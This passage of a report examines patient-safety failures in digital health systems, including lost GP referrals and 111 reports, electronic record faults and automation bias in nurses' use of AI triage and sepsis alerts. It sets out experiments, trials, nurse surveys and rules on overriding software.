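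A phone call may take longer to connect, but the caller knows that someone has received the message, which the sender of an email can't know unless the recipient replies. For an urgent correction, the sender could email and phone at once, or email first and phone if nobody acknowledges it within a few minutes.

### Online requests to GP practices

Many English practices have replaced email with online consultation tools, in which patients describe a problem in free text or answer set questions. Staff then decide what happens next. HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (2024) investigated the risks. The investigators held focus groups with 35 patients, spoke to staff from 16 practices or groups of practices, and interviewed five software developers. They also searched the national database of serious incidents and coroners' warnings.

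In one incident in the database, a patient's history was lost between two requests. The patient filled in the online form about a skin problem and mentioned having had skin cancer before. A GP phoned the next day and made a non-urgent referral to a skin specialist, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected. While waiting for the appointment, the patient sent a second request because the problem was getting worse. The new symptoms suggested a more aggressive cancer, but this time the patient did not mention the previous skin cancer. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. A GP saw the patient two weeks later and made an urgent referral, and the patient eventually needed complex surgery.

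The patient had provided all the important facts, but in two separate forms. The practice's own investigator thought that the form's questions had contributed, as had the way the tool worked with other systems to show past contacts and medical history. A tool that displayed the two requests side by side would have made the change obvious. But the staff member was also wrong to assume that a specialist was following the patient up, since the patient was still waiting for a first appointment.

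HSSIB found only a few formal reports of harm. Of the 50,870 serious incidents reported between 2021 and 2023, 469 (fewer than 1%) came from general practice, although most patient contacts take place there. Only 18 of those involved remote care. Staff told the investigators about other cases that had caused harm or could have done so, and admitted that they did not always report them. Researchers elsewhere have described safety incidents in remote primary care as extremely rare. The low numbers could mean that care is safe, or that staff are too busy to file reports or do not recognise a delay as an incident. Focus groups and practice visits cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not measure how often incidents happen.

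The investigators also saw staff copying requests from the online tool into patients' records by hand. Several times, the text had ended up in the wrong patient's notes. That error can harm two people, because one record lacks a symptom and the other lists a symptom the patient doesn't have.

#### Closing the form

Several practices had responded to the volume of requests by limiting when patients could send them, or how many they would accept each day. They did this partly for safety, because an unread request might describe an emergency. But patients sometimes used up the day's allowance within minutes. At one practice, investigators watched a father come in at 9.30 am, after a night shift, to get help for his sick son. The online form had closed and no appointments were left, so the receptionist told him to call 111.

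The 2024 contract arrangements already called for practices to accept online requests throughout core hours. Under a firmer requirement that took effect in October 2025, practices must keep their forms open for non-urgent requests from 8 am to 6.30 pm on weekdays. They can therefore no longer control the queue by capping daily requests. If a practice receives 100 requests a day and can read only 80, it will have 100 unread requests by Friday evening.

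An open form is safer for the father, whose request would at least reach the practice. It may be less safe for someone already in the queue, if staff get to requests later or skim them. Labelling the form "non-urgent" only partly helps, because patients have to judge whether breathlessness or a changing mole is urgent. Safety therefore depends largely on whether staff look briefly at every new request soon after it arrives or work through them in order.

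### An urgent referral that became routine

Mark Simpson, aged 59, told his GP about chest pain in May 2025. The GP referred him urgently to a cardiologist, who would normally have seen him within six to eight weeks. Simpson was still waiting when he died of heart failure on 22 October.

A consultant had reviewed the referral without marking it as urgent. *Coroner's safety report sent to Secretary of State and Royal College* (2026), by Deka Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the family, explains that the consultant assumed the GP's "urgent" would carry through to the next step. But the clerk who made the booking saw only the consultant's notes, not the GP's form. Simpson received a letter saying that the hospital would see him in about April 2026. The consultant said that he had never been trained in the process.

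The GP had assessed the urgency correctly, and nobody decided to change it. The urgency level was lost because the process required a second person to enter it again. Keeping the GP's level unless the consultant actively changed it would remove this risk. Some referrals would then stay urgent unnecessarily, but that is less dangerous than an urgent referral being downgraded by mistake.

On 19 September, Simpson rang 111 and reported about seven hours of chest pain. The service told him to call 999 if the pain became dramatically worse or he felt breathless, and sent a detailed summary to his GP practice. A staff member without medical training read the summary and did not pass it to a clinician. The coroner found that the practice had not added the 111 report to Simpson's medical record (Wilson, 2026, *Mark Simpson*). Deka Chambers adds that one line in the record mentioned the call, but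 not the pain or how long it had lasted. A GP would have had to search the attached documents to find out.

On 20 October, Simpson told a practice nurse about another episode of chest pain three days earlier. The nurse consulted a GP, who knew about the urgent referral and advised that Simpson should get immediate help if the pain returned. The GP told the inquest that knowing about the seven-hour episode would have changed this advice.

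The practice had a chance to act even without the missing summary. Simpson had also reported chest pain there on 29 September, and a heart tracing that day was abnormal, but staff decided they did not need to contact him. Wilson found that an urgent cardiology appointment would probably have led to a referral for an urgent heart scan. The scan might have led to treatment that could have prevented Simpson's death at that time.

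Wilson's warning was about what happened to the 111 report. The Royal College of General Practitioners (2026) agreed that a clinician must review such reports before anyone decides that they need no action, and that practices must add them to the record. It promised to ask its informatics group why this does not always happen. The health department replied that the GP contract already requires practices to review 111 reports within set times (DHSC, 2026). At Simpson's practice, clinicians now read every report from 111 and out-of-hours services and type the important details into the record, where colleagues can see them without opening an attachment.

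This change should prevent the same mistake, but it takes a lot of clinicians' time. Many 111 reports describe minor problems that need no follow-up, so a GP who reads dozens of them may start to skim, as nurses do with frequent sepsis alerts. The practice plans to audit the new process after three to six months. Counting opened reports would not be enough, because a GP can open a report and miss the line about chest pain.

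### Results that staff close too soon

The last step, closing the task, takes it off the worklist. Stephen Rhodes, aged 66, saw his GP on 13 September 2024 because he was increasingly short of breath. The GP ordered a blood test for a substance that rises in heart failure, and the result was very high. The laboratory advised a specialist assessment and a heart scan within two weeks. Pulse's *NHSE told to review how labs flag abnormal results to GPs* reports that staff then filed the result because of a mistaken belief. Rhodes later died, and the coroner asked NHS England to review its guidance on how laboratories flag abnormal results.

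Better flags might help, but this report already contained a clear recommendation and a deadline. A stronger safeguard would stop staff from filing a result with a recommended referral until they had made the referral or entered a reason for not making it. Staff could still enter a careless reason, but they would at least be prompted when they were about to make the mistake.

A sender can also close a task too early. In November 2025, HSSIB described a hospital unit that had failed for about a year to send discharge summaries, the letters that tell GPs what happened in hospital and what to do next. The unit used the same software as the rest of the hospital, but its process for signing off the letters was different, and staff found it unclear. The hospital learned about the problem only when a GP got in touch. When it checked all the affected letters, it found several near misses and one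 case of harm.

Elsewhere, GPs had noticed missing summaries but not told the hospital. A GP may see one missing summary as a minor nuisance, unaware that hundreds of others are missing too. Hospitals that treat a lack of complaints as proof that the system works can therefore miss a fault for years.

### Faults that recur across record systems

The discharge letters were one example in a wider review. HSSIB read the summaries of 112 investigations published between 2018 and 2025 and found 63 that dealt with problems in electronic patient records. It then read 50 reports in full. The review cannot show how common these problems are, because HSSIB chooses what to investigate. But the same kinds of fault recurred over seven years, despite national recommendations intended to fix them.

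Staff often could not find information they needed because they lacked access or the screen was too cluttered. Temporary staff at several organisations could not log in to the systems they needed for their work. In one maternity department, a midwife logged software faults in a spreadsheet on a shared device that the hospital's IT team could not see.

Some of the most dangerous faults came from the changes hospitals made to fit a system to their own work. One hospital had recently extended its prescribing software from adult wards to children's wards. A four-year-old girl there needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day. The doctor picked an adult strength from a quick list, and the software filled in an adult dose, which the doctor had to replace by hand. The prescription went through at 15,000 units, about ten times the intended dose. She received five doses over three days, which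 contributed to bleeding around her brain.

The software did not check the dose against the child's weight, though it might have worked acceptably for the adults it was first set up for. Triage tools can fail in the same way when a hospital extends them to new groups of patients. In the Boston test of Epic's sepsis model, for example, the same threshold missed a much larger share of sepsis cases in young patients than in old ones.

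Hospitals might catch such faults if the staff who will use a system try it on realistic cases before it goes live. HSSIB found that this happened too rarely, partly because wards could not spare the staff. The staff who did take part were not always the ones who would use the system.

### When the whole system goes down

On 4 August 2022, ransomware hit Advanced, which supplies the Adastra software. Most NHS 111 services used Adastra to manage patients' cases, including referring callers to ambulance services, booking out-of-hours appointments and arranging emergency prescriptions. When Advanced took its systems offline, staff switched to pen and paper. The attackers had got in through a customer account that required only a password. The UK's data protection regulator fined Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025.

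Call handlers can still assess patients during such an outage, but handing them over to clinicians is harder. A handler who decides that a patient needs a call back within two hours normally adds them to a clinician's worklist with a click. With paper notes, someone has to carry, phone or email the details to the clinician, who has no single screen showing who has waited longest. If the patient rings again, the next handler may not be able to see the first call. Once the system returns, staff have to type in the paper notes, and until they finish, the record looks complete even though those notes are missing.

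Planned upgrades can cause the same problem for shorter periods. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems* describes an investigation, launched in January 2026, into how NHS organisations prepare for losing their record systems and what they learn afterwards. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in spring 2027. Its earlier review found that staff training did not always cover what to do when the system fails.

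## How staff weigh the software's advice

When a recommendation reaches the right screen, a nurse still has to decide whether to follow it. Hospitals rely on nurses to catch the software's mistakes, but a nurse can also overrule the software when it is right.

### A hundred recommendations

Suppose the software recommends an acuity level for 100 patients and gets 10 wrong. The nurse spots 6 of the 10 mistakes but also rejects 9 of the 90 correct recommendations.

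| | Nurse accepts | Nurse rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right (90) | 81 patients at the correct level | 9 new errors |
| Software is wrong (10) | 4 errors remain | 6 errors corrected |

This leaves 13 errors, three more than if the nurse had accepted every recommendation. If the nurse had rejected only 3 of the correct recommendations, 7 errors would remain. The nurse spots the software's mistakes equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often they reject correct ones.

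The example assumes that a nurse who rejects a wrong level always chooses the right one. On a five-level scale, a nurse may rightly reject level 4 for a patient who belongs in level 2, but then choose level 3. The example also counts all errors equally. If the 6 corrected errors were undertriaged strokes and the 9 new ones were sprained ankles moved up a level, patients would be safer despite the higher total.

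As the software improves, a nurse can reject fewer of its correct recommendations before adding more errors than they remove. Suppose a nurse catches 60% of the software's mistakes, however many it makes. If the software is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000, the nurse corrects 60 errors and can reject up to 60 of the 900 correct recommendations (6.7%) without increasing the total number of errors. If it is wrong for only 20 in 1,000, the nurse corrects 12 and can reject up to 12 of the 980 correct ones (1.2%).

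The share of recommendations that a nurse accepts shows little about how well the nurse tells right recommendations from wrong ones. The nurse who left 7 errors accepted 91 of the 100 recommendations. Another nurse could also accept 91 but leave 19 errors, by accepting all 10 wrong recommendations and rejecting 9 right ones. As with TriageGO at Yale, agreeing with the software more often would not necessarily improve a nurse's triage.

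### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. The bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a nurse follows wrong advice, for example by leaving a grey, sweating patient in level 3 because the software recommends it. In an error of omission, a nurse fails to act because the software gave no prompt, for example by not rechecking a feverish patient because no sepsis alert has appeared.

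Nurses can show automation bias without being careless, because following a tool that is right nine times in ten is usually sensible. A nurse who checks every recommendation will spend most of that effort confirming correct answers, but it is hard to know which ones to check.

Working conditions affect how much staff can check the software's advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that heavy workload, complex tasks, short time limits and trust in the system make automation bias more likely. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* adds the effort of verifying the advice. All of these apply at a busy triage desk, where staff may have little besides the patient to check the software's reasons against.

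Inexperience also seems to increase the risk of automation bias. Kücking (2024) found that non-specialists had the most to gain from decision support in wound assessment but were also the most prone to this bias. This is a problem for triage, because new nurses benefit most from a second opinion and are least able to tell when it is wrong. The evidence is limited. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found only three that suggested the risk differed by role or experience.

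Seeing the software's advice before assessing the patient may also sway a nurse's judgment through anchoring, the pull of early information on later judgments. A nurse who sees "level 3" first may pay more attention to signs that fit level 3. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for time-critical care, a surgical resident said that people soon anchor on the AI without realising it, and added, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". The resident had no idea how accurate the AI was, but assumed that its developers had trained it on the best standard.

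### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by including wrong advice in a set of cases whose correct answers they know. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

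| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. The fall in accuracy is measured against their accuracy with correct advice, though, so it combines the harm from wrong advice with any help from correct advice. The fall from their unaided accuracy was probably smaller. The radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, and no patient depended on their answers.

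In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 nurses and doctors to judge from images whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound, and collected 1,338 decisions. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 91%. Incorrect recommendations significantly reduced accuracy because participants were willing to follow those too.

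Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment closest to triage nursing, which tested 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant monitored 10 patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. Depending on the case, they also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

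Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the predictions were most wrong. The share of correct answers cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably reflects how far the concern ratings moved in the wrong direction. Participants could see the vital signs and could have noticed that the prediction did not fit them.

The Ohio State researchers also found that neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case, so people could improve on the algorithm if they resisted its bad predictions. Working nurses made up less than 3% of the group, and experienced triage nurses might resist better. A triage nurse can also see the patient, whereas the participants had only a screen. None of these experiments tested working triage nurses with real patients, so their exact error rates may not apply in an emergency department.

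### Explanations as a remedy

One proposed remedy is for the software to explain its advice so that staff can spot bad reasoning. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has called on developers to make the logic of AI models as transparent as possible.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), each person first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's prediction; three of those six predictions came from models that the researchers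 had deliberately biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. For the biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, a sign of age. The last row of the table combines the university's figures with one from Healthcare Dive.

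| Advice shown | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | about −9.0 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and that gain could be due to chance. Unlike the mammogram experiment, this one compared wrong advice with no advice, so the 11.3-point drop is a better estimate of the harm from the advice itself.

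A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not why. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice the bright patches over bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was using age as a substitute for evidence of pneumonia. A written reason such as "rated high because the patient is over 80" might have been easier to reject, so the result does not rule out that other kinds of explanation could help.

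Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The last increase was not statistically significant. In the Ohio State experiment, the AI's notes on the patient's data made little difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and participants followed it even when the notes did not support it.

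Triage tools mostly explain their recommendations in words or lists of risk factors, which clinicians prefer. Hong and colleagues found that clinicians considered technical displays a burden and favoured plain-language summaries that follow clinical guidelines. But an explanation that is easier to read doesn't necessarily make errors easier to spot. A well-written explanation may make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, particularly when a language model writes the explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this effect as plausible but reports finding no study that had tested it directly.

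### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Staff can also gain too little from software because they don't act on good advice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest during a call can send the right crew and tell the caller how to start chest compressions.

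The software analyzed each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software did not explain its alerts.

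The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had suspected an arrest and the national registry later confirmed one.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher missed it | 22 | 32 |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |

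None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software hid it. Dispatchers seem to have mostly continued with their own questions until they were convinced.

Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the software identified 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But fewer than 1% of calls involved a cardiac arrest, and only 17.8% of the arrests the software flagged were confirmed (its positive predictive value), compared with 55.8% of those dispatchers identified.

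A dispatcher who doubted any particular alert was therefore usually right. The same problem causes alert fatigue with sepsis tools. But wrongly ignoring an alert can do far more harm than wrongly following one. Following every alert in both groups would have identified the 54 missed arrests but required 1,519 extra ambulance dispatches, about 28 for each arrest, increasing the number of ambulances sent out by 2.7%. Whether a city should accept this depends on how many ambulances it can spare and on how many of the 54 patients would have survived with earlier help, which the trial did not measure.

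Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. This is true of the 22 missed arrests, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a 10-point improvement. Because dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without an alert, the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. If they had missed arrests at the same rate with alerts as without, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 instead of 22. The difference of eight may be due to the alerts or to chance.

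Every dispatcher also worked both with and without the alerts. If dispatchers learned to notice new warning signs from the alerts, they would have performed better in both groups, which would have hidden some of the alerts' benefit. Blomberg and colleagues later thought they should have given the dispatchers more training on the tool.

The dispatchers and the radiologists reading mammograms made opposite mistakes, perhaps because of what they had seen of each tool. The first 10 suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, while about four in five alerts at the Copenhagen dispatch desk were false. People who judge a tool by its record will follow a usually accurate tool too readily and doubt a frequently wrong one too often. Staff therefore can't tell from their experience of the tool alone whether its advice about the next patient is correct.

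### What nurses say about the tools

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments between June and August 2025 for *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*. All had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system reads the patient's vital signs and main complaint and recommends a triage level, which the nurse can accept or change.

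The researchers asked about psychological safety, meaning a nurse's sense that they can use, question or override the AI, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame. They also asked about perceived risk, which covered worries about clinical errors, unclear law and professional responsibility. Nurses rated statements on these and other subjects from 1 to 7.

Nurses who felt safer questioning the AI liked it more. A nurse whose psychological safety score was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) higher tended to have an attitude score 0.40 standard deviations higher, after allowing for the other factors. The figures were 0.48 for how well the tool fitted the nurse's work and 0.39 for how understandable its reasons seemed. A favourable attitude was strongly associated with intending to keep using the system.

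Perceived risk seemed to weaken the link between liking the tool and intending to use it. A nurse might approve of the tool but hesitate to rely on it because of the possible consequences of an error. The effect was small, and its margin of error included zero.

The survey cannot establish cause. All the answers came from one questionnaire, and a nurse who likes the system may give favourable answers to everything. It also measured intentions rather than triage decisions, so it does not show whether nurses who are keen to use the tool judge its advice well or accept everything it recommends. Fear of blame could plausibly make nurses accept advice they believe is wrong, but researchers would need records of triage decisions to test this.

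Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025. Ten had used an AI triage system. Nurses liked the speed and consistency of AI triage. One said that nurses did not distrust AI itself, but did not know how it reached its judgments. Another described windows popping up one after another while five or six patients queued. Such a tool can take up the time a nurse needs to check its advice.

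Users told Mao and colleagues that they could change the AI's level when they disagreed with it, but had no clear rules for doing so. Nurses didn't know who would be responsible if a patient was harmed. One asked who would answer for a delay if a nurse had strictly followed the system. Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may therefore follow the AI while senior nurses hesitate to overrule it, though they did not observe either behaviour. Head nurses helped recruit the participants, which may have discouraged criticism.

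In another interview study, *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 13 of 14 nurses described AI tools as support for their decisions. One said, "It helps, not decides", and added that they still relied on their experience. The researchers caution that such comments reflect perceptions and don't show that decisions improved.

Nurses may believe they rely on their own judgment even when the software influences it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 12 participants ignored the AI's recommendations. But an emergency physician had changed some decisions after seeing the advice and was not always sure the changes were right. A senior surgeon, who found it "discomfiting" when the AI disagreed, began to second-guess the decision. Interviews can reveal this uncertainty, but not whether the final decisions were better.

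A nurse's ability to disagree with the software also depends on having information it lacks. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes interviews in which Swedish primary care nurses said that text-based triage had deprived them of their "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's voice, breathing or hesitation. A nurse who works from the same typed message as the software has fewer independent grounds for rejecting its advice.

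### Design changes with and without evidence

Asking for the nurse's judgment before showing the software's recommendation could reduce anchoring. The nurse would enter a triage level, see the software's level and then decide whether to change their own. Disagreement would prompt a second look, and the hospital would have a record of the nurse's independent judgment.

In experiments, researchers have had clinicians judge a case before seeing the software's advice, but the evidence that this order reduces automation bias is weak. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered with the AI's output. Even after committing to an answer, they sometimes changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves, though at other times the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When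 only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* also had 50 physicians propose a plan for a patient with chest pain before they consulted an AI. Neither study compared this order with showing the advice first, so they don't show which leads to fewer errors. Asking first could also cause errors, because a nurse who has committed to level 3 may defend that choice and reject a correct level 2. In the 100-patient example, the nurse might catch more of the 10 wrong recommendations but reject more of the 90 right ones. On a busy shift, nurses might also enter a hurried guess to reach the recommendation.

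Warning users about errors has more direct experimental support. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how far participants adopted the AI's bias. The researchers invented the diseases, the images and the AI so that previous knowledge could not affect the results. Triage nurses have medical knowledge, so a warning might add less, and they see hundreds of patients, so its effect might wear off.

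Other changes are still proposals, such as using a second model to judge when the first is likely to be wrong and hide its advice in those cases. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested this on emergency triage, but with simulated clinicians who followed simple rules. Under one rule, they always accepted the AI's advice about patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. Real nurses are less predictable, and some might take a missing recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong, which would cause errors of omission.

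Another proposal is for the software to summarise the patient's information without recommending a decision. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* had fewer concerns about this, and one expected such summaries to be "pretty objective". But another pointed out that a summary can emphasise the wrong fact or play down an important one. A nurse may find such an error harder to notice than a wrong acuity level, because there is no recommendation to disagree with.

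Blomberg and colleagues recommend reducing false alarms in the Copenhagen alerts and improving how dispatchers and the software interact. Jiang and colleagues suggest defining responsibilities more clearly and protecting nurses from blame when they follow hospital procedures in good faith. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither study tested them. Clearer responsibilities would also depend on the hospital's rules for refusing the software's recommendations.

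The Ohio State researchers argue that hospitals should test staff and software together, using cases in which the software performs well, moderately and badly. A hospital could add wrong recommendations to a training exercise based on old cases, then count how many wrong and how many correct recommendations the nurses reject. Testing the software alone would reveal its 10 errors in 100 patients, but not whether the department would end up with 7 errors or 13.

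## Overriding the software and reassessing the patient

A training exercise can show how often nurses recognise a wrong recommendation. During a shift, they also need the authority to override it, sometimes against a colleague's instructions. If everyone misses the error at first, it may still be caught when a nurse checks the waiting room, or when the patient feels worse at home and rings back.

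| Check | What triggers it | Who can use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Something about the patient doesn't fit the recommendation | The nurse, or in some hospitals only a physician | The nurse complies for fear of discipline |
| Escalation | Doubt or disagreement | A senior nurse, physician or clinical advisor | The senior colleague repeats the software's advice |
| Repeat assessment | Time passing, or a visible change | The triage nurse | Nobody measures vital signs |
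| Call-back advice | A change in symptoms at home | The patient or family | The advice names the wrong sign, or the next clinician ignores it |

### A dialysis patient in Nevada

Adam Hart has worked as a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. A few years ago he was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis alert appeared in the hospital's record system. Following protocol, the charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

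Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account to Scientific American. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case, but said that AI is one of many tools that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. The story does not establish what the fluid would have done or that the alert was wrong. Low blood pressure is a common sign of severe sepsis, and Hart's objection was to the treatment.

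The alert became an order in stages. The software flagged possible sepsis, the hospital's protocol specified fluids for flagged patients, and the charge nurse told Hart to follow the protocol. Staff still formally had the final decision, but by then Hart could refuse only by defying a colleague.

Hospitals attach protocols to alerts because staff who debate every step may treat sepsis too late. A protocol could require staff to check for kidney failure before giving fluids without slowing treatment much. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Clinicians can also see a dialysis catheter, which is much easier to notice than either of those signs.

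### When an override needs a doctor's approval

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who found the BioButton's alerts vague, once followed a sepsis alert against her own judgement. She was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient, unless a physician approved an exception, and she could face discipline if she departed from it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative for sepsis.

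*Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's retelling of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story, includes the hospital's reply. UC Davis said it recommends blood tests after a sepsis alert but does not require them, and that nurses face discipline for an override only if what they do is "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol is wrong for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the physician.

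Beebe and the hospital disagree about whether the protocol was compulsory, though both accounts involve calling a physician. The written rule may matter less than what nurses believe about it. Beebe can cite the protocol if she follows a false alert, but she has to defend her own decision if she rejects a true one. A nurse in that position may follow an alert even when she is fairly sure it is false. Clinicians quoted in the same article warned that staff who face penalties for overriding the software will come to rely on it more.

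The blood test was easier to justify than the fluids in the Nevada case. Leukaemia weakens the immune system, so a missed infection could kill the patient quickly, and drawing blood usually does little harm. A hospital could reasonably ask for a physician's agreement before a nurse skips a test like this, but let any nurse pause a risky treatment until a physician has seen the patient.

### What the union's surveys measured

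National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, says AI often contradicts nurses' judgement and endangers patients. In 2024 it called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. It wants nurses to be able to override the software without retaliation.

In the earlier of the union's two surveys on this, reported by Becker's, 24% of 1,042 nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor to do so, and 31% were not allowed to override it.

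More than 2,300 nurses answered the second survey between January and March 2024. Most of its questions applied only to nurses whose employers used a particular kind of software.

| Software the employer used | Finding among those nurses |
|---|---|
| Acuity scores for planning staffing (half of respondents) | 69% said the score did not match their own assessment |
| Computer-generated handovers (about 12% of respondents) | 48% said the reports did not match their assessment |
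| Devices that capture images and sound, for example to score pain or wounds | 29% could not change the software's assessment |
| Scores that predict outcomes, complications or discharge | 40% could not change the score |

The 29% applies only to workplaces with image and sound devices, though Healthcare Brew, a news site, reported it as the share of respondents who couldn't override AI with their own judgement.

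The sample is also a problem because all the respondents were union members, and the union gave no response rate or sampling method. Nurses with a complaint were probably more likely to answer. A nurse's disagreement with a score also doesn't show which was right.

"Acuity" in this survey means how much nursing care a ward patient needs, and hospitals use it to decide how many nurses to schedule. It differs from the urgency level that a triage nurse assigns, but an error in it can still affect patient safety. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a Kaiser nurse in San Francisco, told the union's magazine that nurses teach patients about their care throughout a stay, but that the software gives points for this only when a discharge is under way (National Nurses United). If a score omits this work, the ward may have too few nurses. Those nurses then have less time to recheck patients. They also fall behind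 on entering information, which Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union, says makes the next scores worse.

Locking a score doesn't necessarily take away a nurse's authority. If nurses could overwrite a risk score, the hospital would lose its record of the software's prediction. It would be better to keep the original score and record the nurse's assessment beside it, with a reason. The 40% figure doesn't measure how many of those nurses could still act on their own judgement.

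### Laws and contracts in 2025 and 2026

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill about clinicians' authority over AI and vetoed another. The signed bill, AB 1979, requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent judgement when software informs a patient's care. It also bans AI from independently performing clinical tasks that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), covers nurses as well as doctors. But its provisions on clinical judgement do not mention retaliation, so a nurse disciplined for overriding the software gets no new way to complain.

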